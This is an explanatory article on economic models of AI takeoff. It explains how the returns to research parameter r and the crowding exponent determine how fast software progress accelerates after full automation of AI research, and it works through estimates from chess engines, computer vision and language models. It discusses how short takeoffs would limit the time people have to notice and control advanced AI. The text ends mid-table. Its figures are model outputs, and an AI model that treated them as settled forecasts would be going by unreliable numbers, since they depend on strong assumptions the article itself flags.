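# How the modeled length of an AI takeoff depends on the returns to AI software research

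## The feedback loop and the parameter that decides its direction

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems would go from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. It could be short if AI systems, which already do part of the work of building their successors, did all of it. Each improvement in AI would then also improve the researchers who make the next one, and years of advances might fit into months. But improvements also get harder to find, which might slow progress instead. In the simplest economic models of this feedback loop, the outcome depends on a single number, r, which economists call the returns to research effort. The growth rate of AI software keeps rising if r is above 1 and keeps falling if r is below 1. Estimates of r from past software research fall on both sides of 1.

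*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports figures from Anthropic on its own research and development. AI systems completed 1 percent of that work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. The paper treats full automation, the point at which AI systems can replace every human researcher at an AI company, as a serious possibility within a few years. This makes it less hypothetical to ask how long people would have, from that point, before the systems were far beyond them.

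### Better software, more researchers

In this literature, software means everything that improves AI apart from more computing hardware: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around the model. Compute is the hardware, or the amount of calculation it can do. The two improve at very different speeds, because a company can use a better AI system for research almost as soon as it exists, while factories have to make better chips before anyone can use them. So the usual thought experiment is to hold the hardware fixed and consider how much software alone could improve AI.

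The software level is the amount of AI performance that a fixed amount of computing yields, so doubling it is like doubling the hardware. A company that runs AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could then run twice as many. Chan and colleagues estimate that it could start with 20 million, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ. They divide OpenAI's capacity to generate text, about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model produces on a task that would fill a human researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

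Some improvements give a company better researchers instead of more of them, and these improvements are hard to count. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) counts a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as halving the cost of running the system would. This conversion requires an estimate of how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, and nobody has good data on that. Perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, in which case gains in capability add more to the research workforce than the usual models allow.

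### Crowding, difficulty and r

A feedback loop does not always accelerate. Better chips have powered better chip-design tools for decades without causing runaway progress. Two forces work against acceleration in research. The first is crowding. A thousand researchers working at the same time get less done than one researcher working a thousand times as long, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The second is growing difficulty, since researchers make the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more effort than the last.

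The returns to research effort, r, combine both forces in one number. r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Effort is cumulative because today's software builds on all the work ever put into it. In a year, 200 people add twice as much to that total as 100 people. Economists would call r an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. When r is 2, increasing cumulative effort by 1 percent improves software by about 2 percent.

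A small example, which ignores crowding, shows why 1 is the dividing line. Suppose an AI company has built up 1,000 researcher-years of effort by the day of full automation, its AI workforce initially adds another 1,000 each year, and the company upgrades its AI researchers only when cumulative effort has doubled. The first round then takes a year. The second round needs 2,000 researcher-years, and its length depends on how much the first round improved the software. If software doubled once, the workforce is twice as large and the second round also takes a year. If software doubled twice, the workforce is four times as large and the second round takes six months. If it rose by only half a doubling, a gain of 41 percent, the second round takes about seventeen months.

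| r | Software gain per round | Second round | Third round | Fourth round | Total time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | about 2.5 million years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | about 20 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | about 2 years |

The last column is a calculation rather than a forecast. It assumes that r stays constant through a million-fold improvement, which is a strong assumption. Software must eventually reach physical and computational limits, and r must fall below 1 before it does, so any acceleration is the steep part of an S-shaped curve. The table still shows the effect of r, because the three companies start out identical and differ only in r.

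Davidson and colleagues point out that human population growth accelerated in a similar way, though more slowly. About 200 million people were alive at the start of the Common Era, and the population took 1,100 years to double. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it, so over the long run doubling the population more than doubled output.

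When r is below 1, software progress still continues, and it can even be fast at first. If millions of AI researchers took over from thousands of human ones, progress could immediately become several times faster. This initial speed-up is separate from r, which determines only how the pace changes afterwards. A large initial speed-up with r at 0.8 could stay ahead of a small one with r at 1.2 for quite a while.

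As a measure of research labor, r also leaves out some obstacles. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and adding researchers does not add chips. Some tasks may resist automation. Training a leading model can take three months or more, no matter how capable the people or machines that designed it are. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on compute and almost no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

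### The time left for people to act

Takeoff duration is the modeled time from full automation to a stated gain in software, such as the million-fold gain in the table. In practice, it serves as an upper limit on the time available to respond. If a model gives eight months, people have to notice what is happening and decide what to do, and their decision has to take effect, all within those eight months. Noticing alone could take a good part of that time, because AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and a company could automate most of its research without outsiders seeing it.

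Chan and colleagues take r from one set of historical estimates, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If a government took a year to write a rule for the systems of that time, those systems would be out of date by ten years of progress at today's pace when it finished.

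Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that faster progress would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work to reduce them, such as safety research, deliberation within the company and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Larger jumps between models would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the mishaps of moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months over a rival would mean a much larger lead in capability, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

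The upper limit is only as reliable as the model that produces it. Slow training runs or regulation could make a real takeoff last much longer than the modeled one. People can also act before full automation, and the main reason to do so is that the modeled takeoffs are short, while legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare these safeguards in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

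### Where the idea and the model came from

The basic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but it doesn't establish how much better, how soon, or whether the next design problem is harder than the last. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get better, the result is a series of improvements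 without an explosion.

Computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985, were the first to write the loop down as equations, but most current models come from the economics of growth. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, yet rich countries had been adding researchers for decades and their growth had not sped up. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) corrected the theory by adding the two forces described above, which economists call "stepping on toes" and "fishing out"; r is the ratio of the exponents that measure them. In the corrected model, a constant number of researchers cannot keep growth going at a steady percentage rate. The number of researchers has to keep growing, which for human researchers ultimately requires population growth, as Jones explains in a later paper. Full automation removes this requirement,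 because once software does the research, better software amounts to a larger population of researchers, without the twenty years that people take to grow up.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the strength of the fishing-out effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They studied industries, products and firms and found research productivity falling nearly everywhere. In their best-known case, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their estimate of r for the US economy as a whole is about 0.32. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports a lower figure, about 0.25, from a replication by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At an r of 0.32, doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by about 25 percent. Growth in such an economy would fizzle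 after full automation if research were the only source of feedback.

The chip example shows that r can stay far above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find. An 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings. Over the same decades chip density doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of density. Davidson and colleagues likewise put r for chip technology at about 5 in recent times. The figure for the whole economy is therefore weak evidence about r for AI software, which needs its own estimates. Bloom and colleagues also count research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. With hardware held fixed, only labor grows, and r for labor alone is lower.

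*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) added automation to the part of the growth model that produces ideas. If every research task is essential and none can easily substitute for another, automating most of them does not make growth explode, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. Automating the last task can, which is why so much of the later work measures takeoff from full automation. If tasks can substitute for each other more easily, automating a large enough share may be enough. The paper also distinguished two things that had both been called a singularity: growth rates that rise without limit but are finite on any given date, and output that becomes infinite in finite time. The second is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real.

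They were also cautious about how far the fishing-out effect would apply to AI. Research is hard for people partly because each of them has to learn so much before reaching the frontier, and an AI system might avoid this difficulty by holding more knowledge. But if good ideas are themselves scarce, being better at searching for them would not make them more plentiful.

Unlike the work above, Davidson (2023), *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is mainly about how long a takeoff lasts. In Davidson's framework, AI capabilities rise continuously with more training compute and better algorithms, and AI gradually takes over the work of improving both. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the main forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to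 AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI within a year after that. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where readers could enter their own parameters.

Davidson's three years cover the period before full automation, while hardware is still growing. The models built around r mostly start where those three years end, and they hold hardware fixed. Epoch AI uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" for the case where r is above 1 and "fizzle" for the case where it is below 1, and sets aside the case where r is exactly 1 as a knife edge. An r of exactly 1 is unlikely, but several of the estimates for software are close to 1.

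## The simplest model: how duration changes as r crosses 1

In the standard model, software growth slows over time when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1, but the time to reach any finite gain changes gradually as r crosses 1. Several estimates of r for software lie close to 1, and an error of a few percent would not greatly change the length of a takeoff. If software is doubling once a month when full automation arrives and AI researchers crowd each other heavily, a million-fold gain takes about 25 months when r is 0.9, 20 months when it is 1 and 17 months when it is 1.1. Without any crowding, the same values of r give 47, 20 and 11 months.

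### From the growth equation to a duration

The model begins with the equation for research that Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the software level, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is the research effort at that moment. The constant c sets the overall speed. The crowding exponent, λ, determines how much extra effort helps. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; when λ is 0.3, they make it only 23 percent faster. The difficulty exponent, β, determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software:

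growth rate = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by 29 percent unless effort rises to make up for it.

This form of the equation also shows why r is the ratio λ/β. The growth rate stays constant when extra effort exactly cancels the added difficulty, which happens when software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this relationship to estimate r from history. If effort and software have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. Cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort, so this matches the definition of r as doublings of software per doubling of cumulative effort.

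Under full automation on fixed hardware, the AI workforce grows in proportion to the software level, which adds the equation E = kA for some constant k. If better software gives a company more capable researchers instead of more of them, the equation holds only if their effective number rises in proportion to the gain in capability. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord thinks the model describes an explosion of labor more than an explosion of intelligence. The model may therefore be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

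Putting kA in place of E gives the growth rate under full automation:

growth rate = c · k^λ · A^m, where m = λ − β

Each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^m, where m is the feedback exponent. Growth therefore speeds up when m is positive and slows down when m is negative. Since β equals λ/r, m equals λ(1 − 1/r), which is zero when r is 1.

Papers express this threshold in different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the ratio λ/β, while *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a sum of exponents that must exceed 1. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent on A in the formula for dA/dt. Ord's r also has its threshold at 1 but otherwise differs from the r used here.

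To get a duration, set A to 1 on the day of full automation. Let D be the starting doubling time, meaning the time that software would take to double if its growth rate stayed where it was on that day. Each small gain in software takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by the speed of progress at that level. Adding up these times from 1 to N gives the time T to an N-fold gain:

T = D · (1 − N^(−m)) / (m · ln 2)

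When m is zero, every doubling takes the same time, and T is D · log2 N, or D times the number of doublings. A million-fold gain is just under 20 doublings. The constants c and k no longer appear because D absorbs them. They affect how fast software grows but not whether growth accelerates. Epoch AI notes the same about the constant in its own version.

D is slightly different from the length of the first doubling, because the growth rate changes while software is doubling. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the difference for an m of 0.39. With a D of 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Published durations can therefore differ by more than 10 percent just because they are based on different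 definitions of the doubling time.

### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

When r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially, like money at a fixed interest rate.

When r is below 1, software grows as a power of time. With no crowding, an r of 0.5 gives an m of −1, and software rises by the same amount every month. An r of 0.8 gives an m of −0.25, and software eventually grows like the fourth power of time. With the same r and a λ of 0.3, it grows like the thirteenth power. All of these curves rise forever, and the last rises very steeply for a long while. "Fizzle" accurately describes the growth rate, which falls toward zero, but it can give the wrong impression of how far software gets.

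When r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the one before by a constant proportion, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite time, D / (m · ln 2). Chan and colleagues use this pattern to estimate that progress would take a year and a half to become ten times faster. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an m of 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent rate for software that makes training more efficient, and add up nine doublings, which take about 17 months.

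Most of the gain in this example comes at the end. With a D of 4.5 months, the formula shows progress becoming ten times faster after 15 months, when software has improved about 370-fold. The improvement reaches a million-fold seven weeks later and, in the formula, becomes infinite a little over two days after that.

The equation must stop describing reality before those two days are over, so they aren't a literal forecast. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with the population still finite. That failure doesn't make the curve a poor summary of the centuries before it. Similarly, Ord points out that an accelerating curve for AI might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities.

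### Why the knife edge matters less for a finite gain

Economists call steady exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it occurs only when r is exactly 1. Tadepalli applies the same term to an estimate of r of 1.07, which covers improvements in the efficiency of AI systems but not the growing range of tasks they can do. The term is accurate for the long-run type of growth but misleading about the time to any particular gain, as the durations below show. They come from the formula above, with a λ of 0.3 and a starting doubling time of one month.

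| Gain in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 1,000-fold | 13 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| Million-fold | 35 months | 20 months | 14 months |
| Billion-fold | 72 months | 30 months | 19 months |
| Infinite | never | never | 29 months |

Only the last row, the time to infinity, depends sharply on whether r is above 1. As r falls toward 1, this time grows without limit, from 29 months when r is 1.2 to 53 months when r is 1.1 and about 40 years when r is 1.01. When r is 1 or below, the model never reaches infinity. The time to a million-fold gain, by contrast, only falls from 20.4 months to 19.5 as r rises from 0.99 to 1.01.

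The other rows differ because small changes in the growth rate add up over more doublings. Near the threshold, the natural logarithm of T falls by about (ln N)/2 for each unit increase in m, so raising m by 0.01 shortens the time to a tenfold gain by about 1 percent, to a thousand-fold gain by 3.5 percent and to a million-fold gain by 7 percent. Forecasts of the first few doublings after full automation can therefore almost ignore r, but an error in r can change the estimated time to a billion-fold gain by a factor of several.

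The time to infinity also depends on how software would grow at levels it will never reach. Ord shows this with equations in which growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. In the column for r = 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 3.5 percent with each doubling, and these increases compound. If each doubling instead added 3.5 percent of the *starting* growth rate, as simple interest does, software would never become infinite, but it would still reach a million-fold gain in about 15 months, compared with 14 in the table. The time people would have before very large gains can therefore be almost the same whether or not a model has a singularity.

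Averaging over possible values of r makes the difference between the time to infinity and the time to a million-fold gain even larger. For illustration, Li and colleagues assume a distribution for r that matches one published 90 percent interval, from 0.73 to 2.09, and gives a 74 percent probability that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, with a 15 percent chance that it exceeds five years and a 7 percent chance that it exceeds ten. The average time is infinite, because the time grows without limit as r falls toward 1. But a million-fold gain takes about seven and a half years when r is barely above 1, given their starting doubling time of 4.5 months.

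Crossing the threshold would also be hard to detect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies a related model in which a different ratio has its threshold at 1. At that threshold, the rate at which improvements amplify each other passes smoothly through zero, so a process that has just crossed looks like ordinary acceleration. Speed is an unreliable sign of crossing, because a surge of money or researchers can speed up development without making it self-amplifying, and a self-amplifying process can start slowly.

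Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. They assume the observer has perfect records and knows exactly what rate of acceleration to look for. If improvements are doublings that arrive at random times, their approximate formula gives about 30 doublings for an r of 1.2 and a λ of 0.3. A million-fold gain is only about 20 doublings, so the takeoff would end before the observer had enough evidence. Smaller and more frequent improvements would help, but even with gains of 10 percent each, the observer would still need the equivalent of about 16 doublings. Real observers might have other evidence, such as records of how much research AI systems are doing.

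### A million-fold gain at different values of r

A million-fold gain is large but not absurd. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation study from a research nonprofit, estimates that the effective compute (the amount of computing, adjusted for better software) used to develop AI has risen roughly tenfold a year. A million-fold increase equals six years of AI progress at that pace. The study cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that such an increase might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

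The table below shows the time to a million-fold gain from a starting doubling time of one month. These durations come from putting round numbers into the formula, not from any published forecast. The columns for the final growth rate show how fast software is growing when it reaches the target, relative to its growth rate on the day of full automation.

| r | Duration, λ = 0.3 | Final growth rate (start = 1) | Duration, λ = 1 | Final growth rate (start = 1) |
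|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 107 months | 0.06 | about 1,800 years | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 35 months | 0.35 | 177 months | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 25 months | 0.63 | 47 months | 0.22 |
| 1 | 20 months | 1 | 20 months | 1 |
| 1.1 | 17 months | 1.5 | 11 months | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | 14 months | 2 | 8 months | 10 |
| 2 | 8 months | 8 | 3 months | 1,000 |

A λ of 1 means no crowding. The value of 0.3 is Forethought's central assumption, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. It means that if the amount of AI labor suddenly doubled, the pace of progress would double 0.3 times. It combines a crowding exponent of 0.6 with the assumption that labor accounts for half of software progress and experimental compute for the other half.

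The table applies the equation well outside the conditions in which economists have checked it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have compared such models with growth rates of a few percent a year, whereas software that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The equation also leaves out any limit on how good software can become and any delay before an improvement produces better AI researchers. For these reasons, the differences between the rows are more informative than any single duration.

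### How crowding changes the pace

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but the size of the change depends on m, the difference between λ and β. The two halves of the table use the same values of r but have very different durations. When r is 1.2, growth after a million-fold gain is twice as fast as at the start if λ is 0.3, and ten times as fast if λ is 1, meaning no crowding. Heavy crowding weakens both the speedup and the slowdown, because a larger AI workforce adds little to the pace and, for a given r, difficulty also rises slowly. Near the threshold, raising r by 0.1 cuts the duration by about a sixth when λ is 0.3 and by almost half when λ is 1.

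The figures from Chan and colleagues show how much λ affects the duration. Their λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, the opposite of crowding. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to 1 or less. With Chan and colleagues' λ, their r of 1.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the formula gives 17 months to a million-fold gain. With the same r and doubling time, it gives 23 months if λ is 1 and 53 months if λ is 0.3. All three cases are explosions by the usual definition, but the slowest takes about three times as long as the fastest.

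Historical data constrain r more than λ. The growth rates of effort and software give r, the ratio of λ to β, but λ and β could both be large or both be small. Forethought treats r as the quantity with the best evidence and chooses λ, the crowding parameter, separately. A perfect measurement of r would therefore show whether growth speeds up or slows down, but the duration would remain uncertain.

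### Why errors below 1 matter more

An error in r changes the modeled length of the takeoff much more below 1 than above it. Without crowding, lowering r from 1 to 0.8 adds 157 months, while raising it to 1.2 removes only 12. With a λ of 0.3, the same changes add 15 months and remove about 6. This is partly because m depends on 1/r, which changes more when r falls by 0.2 than when it rises by 0.2. The main reason, though, is that when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the final doublings take up most of the time. When r is above 1, the final doublings become so short that shortening them further saves almost no time.

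Takeoff has a minimum duration however high r is, because β is positive and m therefore can never be larger than λ. If improvements never became harder to find, a million-fold gain starting from a one-month doubling time would still take 4.7 months with a λ of 0.3 and 1.4 months with a λ of 1. With an r of 2, the same gain takes 8 months and 3 months respectively, so raising r above 2 can't cut the time to a third of its length. A takeoff lasting weeks or days instead of months requires a shorter initial doubling time.

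Tadepalli's estimate of r gives a lopsided range of takeoff lengths. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With a λ of 0.3 and a one-month doubling time, the modeled takeoff lasts 17 months at the central value, 7 months at the upper end and 52 years at the lower end.

Putting an average r into the formula can therefore be misleading. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, and that there is no crowding. The formula gives 177 months for 0.8 and 8 months for 1.2. The average r is 1, which gives 20 months, while the average of the two durations is 92 months. Neither figure is close to either of the actual possibilities. Someone deciding how early to prepare has to take the 8-month case seriously despite the much longer average, because it is as likely as the 177-month case.

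### The starting pace and the size of the workforce

Halving the starting doubling time, D, halves the duration, T, whatever r and λ are. D depends on how fast software was improving before full automation and on the initial speed-up when AI systems take over. Forethought assumes that software had recently been doubling every 3 months and that full automation makes progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a central value of 8. D is then between about three days and a month and a half, with a central value of 11 days. Chan and colleagues include no initial speed-up and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. They measure the efficiency of training, whereas Forethought measures how useful software is for research, so the two starting points aren't directly comparable.

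Still, D matters at least as much as r over much of its plausible range. With an r of 1.2 and a λ of 0.3, a million-fold gain takes about six weeks at the fastest of these doubling times, five months at Forethought's central one and more than five years at the slowest. The initial speed-up can also outweigh r. With Forethought's 3-month baseline, a million-fold gain takes 13 months if r is 0.8 and full automation makes progress eight times faster, but 22 months if r is 1.2 and progress becomes only twice as fast.

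If progress came in large steps, the date would be uncertain even if D, r and λ were known exactly. Li and colleagues model improvements as arriving at random times instead of along a smooth curve, and find that the threshold stays at r = 1 but the dates spread out. If each improvement is a doubling, m is 0.39 and the first doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, the average time to infinity is 19 months, with a 5 percent chance of less than 10 months and a 5 percent chance of more than 32. Smaller steps narrow this range, because random delays tend to average out over many improvements.

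The distinction between D and m also applies to attempts to slow a takeoff. If a company permanently assigned half of its AI workforce to safety research or other work that doesn't improve AI software, D would lengthen and r would stay the same. With an r of 1.2, a million-fold gain would take twice as long without crowding, but only 23 percent longer with a λ of 0.3, because under heavy crowding the remaining half would still make most of the progress that the whole workforce would. Moving a *growing* share of the workforce changes m. Using the central values from Chan and colleagues, Li and colleagues calculate that turning acceleration into steady exponential growth would require moving 47 percent of the workforce by the time software has improved tenfold and 85 percent by a thousand-fold gain. Continuing on that path to a million-fold gain would require 98 percent, and the takeoff would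 last seven and a half years instead of 17 months.

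## Estimates of r from past research: chess, computer vision and language models

The best data on past software research come from a chess engine and give an r of 0.83, slightly below the threshold. For three fields of AI research, including language models, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the data for each field consist of little more than one average growth rate. If software doubles once a month at full automation and there is no crowding, a million-fold gain takes about nine years with an r of 0.83 and three months with an r of 1.9. The choice of method matters as much as the choice of field, since the same chess data give an r of 2.4 if one simply divides the growth of software by the growth of effort.

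### Getting r out of a historical record

To estimate r, researchers need to measure effort and software efficiency over the same period and have a way to relate the two. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared four ways of doing this and tried them on the US economy and five kinds of software.

Software efficiency has to be inferred, usually by picking a task and a level of performance and recording how much less compute later programs need to reach it. If a new image classifier matches an old one with half the training compute, software efficiency has doubled. Research effort is harder to measure because the possible measures, such as the number of researchers, papers published, money spent and experiments run, can grow at quite different rates.

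The simplest method estimates r by dividing the average growth rate of software, g_A, by the average growth rate of effort, g_E. This is exact if both have grown at steady rates. The growth equation implies that g_A itself grows at the rate λ·g_E − β·g_A. When progress is slowing down, this rate is negative, so r = λ/β is smaller than g_A/g_E and the method overstates r. When progress is speeding up, the method understates r.

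A more demanding method uses the whole record. Between any two dates, the growth equation implies

A₂^β − A₁^β = β · c · (E^λ added up over the time between them)

Software raised to the power β should therefore rise in proportion to accumulated effort, discounted for crowding. Erdil and colleagues add random noise to this equation and search for the values of λ, β and c that make the observed history most likely. Because the equation has three unknowns and noise, they need at least four measurements of software, and in practice many more.

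When research effort and output have grown in step, as they have in the US economy, even a long record may provide little information beyond the ratio of λ to β. The number of researchers and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data therefore provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. They estimate λ for the economy at 1.33, with a standard error (the typical size of the statistical error) of 0.82. They could not rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity.

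### A chess engine with good records

Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, is a rare case with detailed data on both research input and software output. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day as the research input. They measured output with 255 readings of the engine's Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players. They converted rating gains into software efficiency based on how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain, with about 99 points equal to one doubling of efficiency.

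Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore chose a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, since one that assumes smooth progress would fit the data poorly. Their best fit has a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). If the error is normally distributed, the probability that r is above 1 is roughly one in eight.

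The number of tests seems to matter for progress, unlike the number of researchers in the US data. If testing had no effect, a fit this good would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the record and used it to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the version that included tests as under the version that left them out. That advantage is modest for a model with so much data, and Erdil and colleagues warn that a different specification could overturn the finding.

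Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency, 55 percent a year, by that of testing, 23 percent, gives a much higher r of about 2.4. The growth equation suggests why this is too high. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain software growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so on this fit its progress was bound to slow down. The division wrongly treats the early pace as permanent.

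With no crowding and an initial rate of one doubling a month, the duration formula gives a million-fold gain in two and a half months if r is 2.4. The durations below use the more careful estimate from the same record.

| r for Stockfish | Million-fold gain, λ = 1 | Million-fold gain, λ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (one standard error low) | about 170 years | about 8 years |
| 0.83 (central) | about 9 years | about 3 years |
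| 0.98 (one standard error high) | about 2 years | 21 months |

In the column for a λ of 1, replacing the rounded r with the unrounded estimate of 0.825 changes 170 years to about 190.

But that column combines an estimated r with a λ that is inconsistent with the chess data. Keeping r at 0.83 while raising λ to 1 requires a β of 1.2, two and a half times the fitted value. If the errors in the fitted λ and β were independent, the standard error of r would be about 0.20. The reported 0.15 implies that the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. With both fitted exponents, each doubling of software slows growth by only about 6 percent, and the central duration falls from nine years to three.

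Stockfish is an imperfect stand-in for AI research in other ways. The number of tests measures experiments, which use computing hardware, more directly than the thinking of the people who propose changes. Developers may also run more tests when they expect a big improvement. Expected progress would then partly drive effort, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Epoch AI still gives chess more weight than the other software fields because the chess data are much better, and it treats the result as weak evidence against an accelerating loop.

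### Four fields with one growth rate each

For most kinds of software, nobody has measured efficiency often enough to fit a curve. Erdil and colleagues found four fields with a published average rate of improvement: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), SAT solvers (programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (a standard method of finding the best plan under constraints). They measured research input by using OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, to count the authors who had published on each subject.

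Because one growth rate can't determine three unknowns, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it as far as the data allow. Their starting assumptions gave r a median of 1 and a 90 percent probability of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. The table shows the resulting medians for λ, β and r.

| Field | Software doubled every | λ | β | r | 90 percent interval for r | Growth rates divided |
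|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 2.14 | 0.65 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, as is the entire interval for SAT solvers. But the evidence behind that interval is weak. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware.

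For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimates of r are close to those found by dividing growth rates. This is expected, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which steady exponential growth in both effort and software was the typical case. The same assumption made r for chess too high by a factor of three. Checking whether it fails as badly in computer vision and reinforcement learning would require detailed records, which these fields lack. If it does, r for computer vision would be about 0.5.

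The separate estimates of λ and β are even less certain. For computer vision, the 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, which includes both severe crowding and researchers making each other many times more productive. Combining the medians of λ and β can also be misleading. For linear programming, dividing 1.26 by 1.29 gives 0.98, just below the threshold, while the median of r itself is 1.08. Using the first value in the formula gives a slowdown and using the second gives an acceleration, though both summarize the same analysis.

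### Language models and paper counts

Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended this approach to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. They measured effort by the number of OpenAlex papers on both natural language processing and deep learning, and also re-estimated r for computer vision and reinforcement learning. A paper count gives more weight to researchers who publish more, which may or may not reflect how much they contribute.

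Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent intervals are 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. The table shows the durations the formula gives for the ends of each interval, starting at one doubling a month.

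| Field | r | Million-fold gain, λ = 1 | Million-fold gain, λ = 0.3 |
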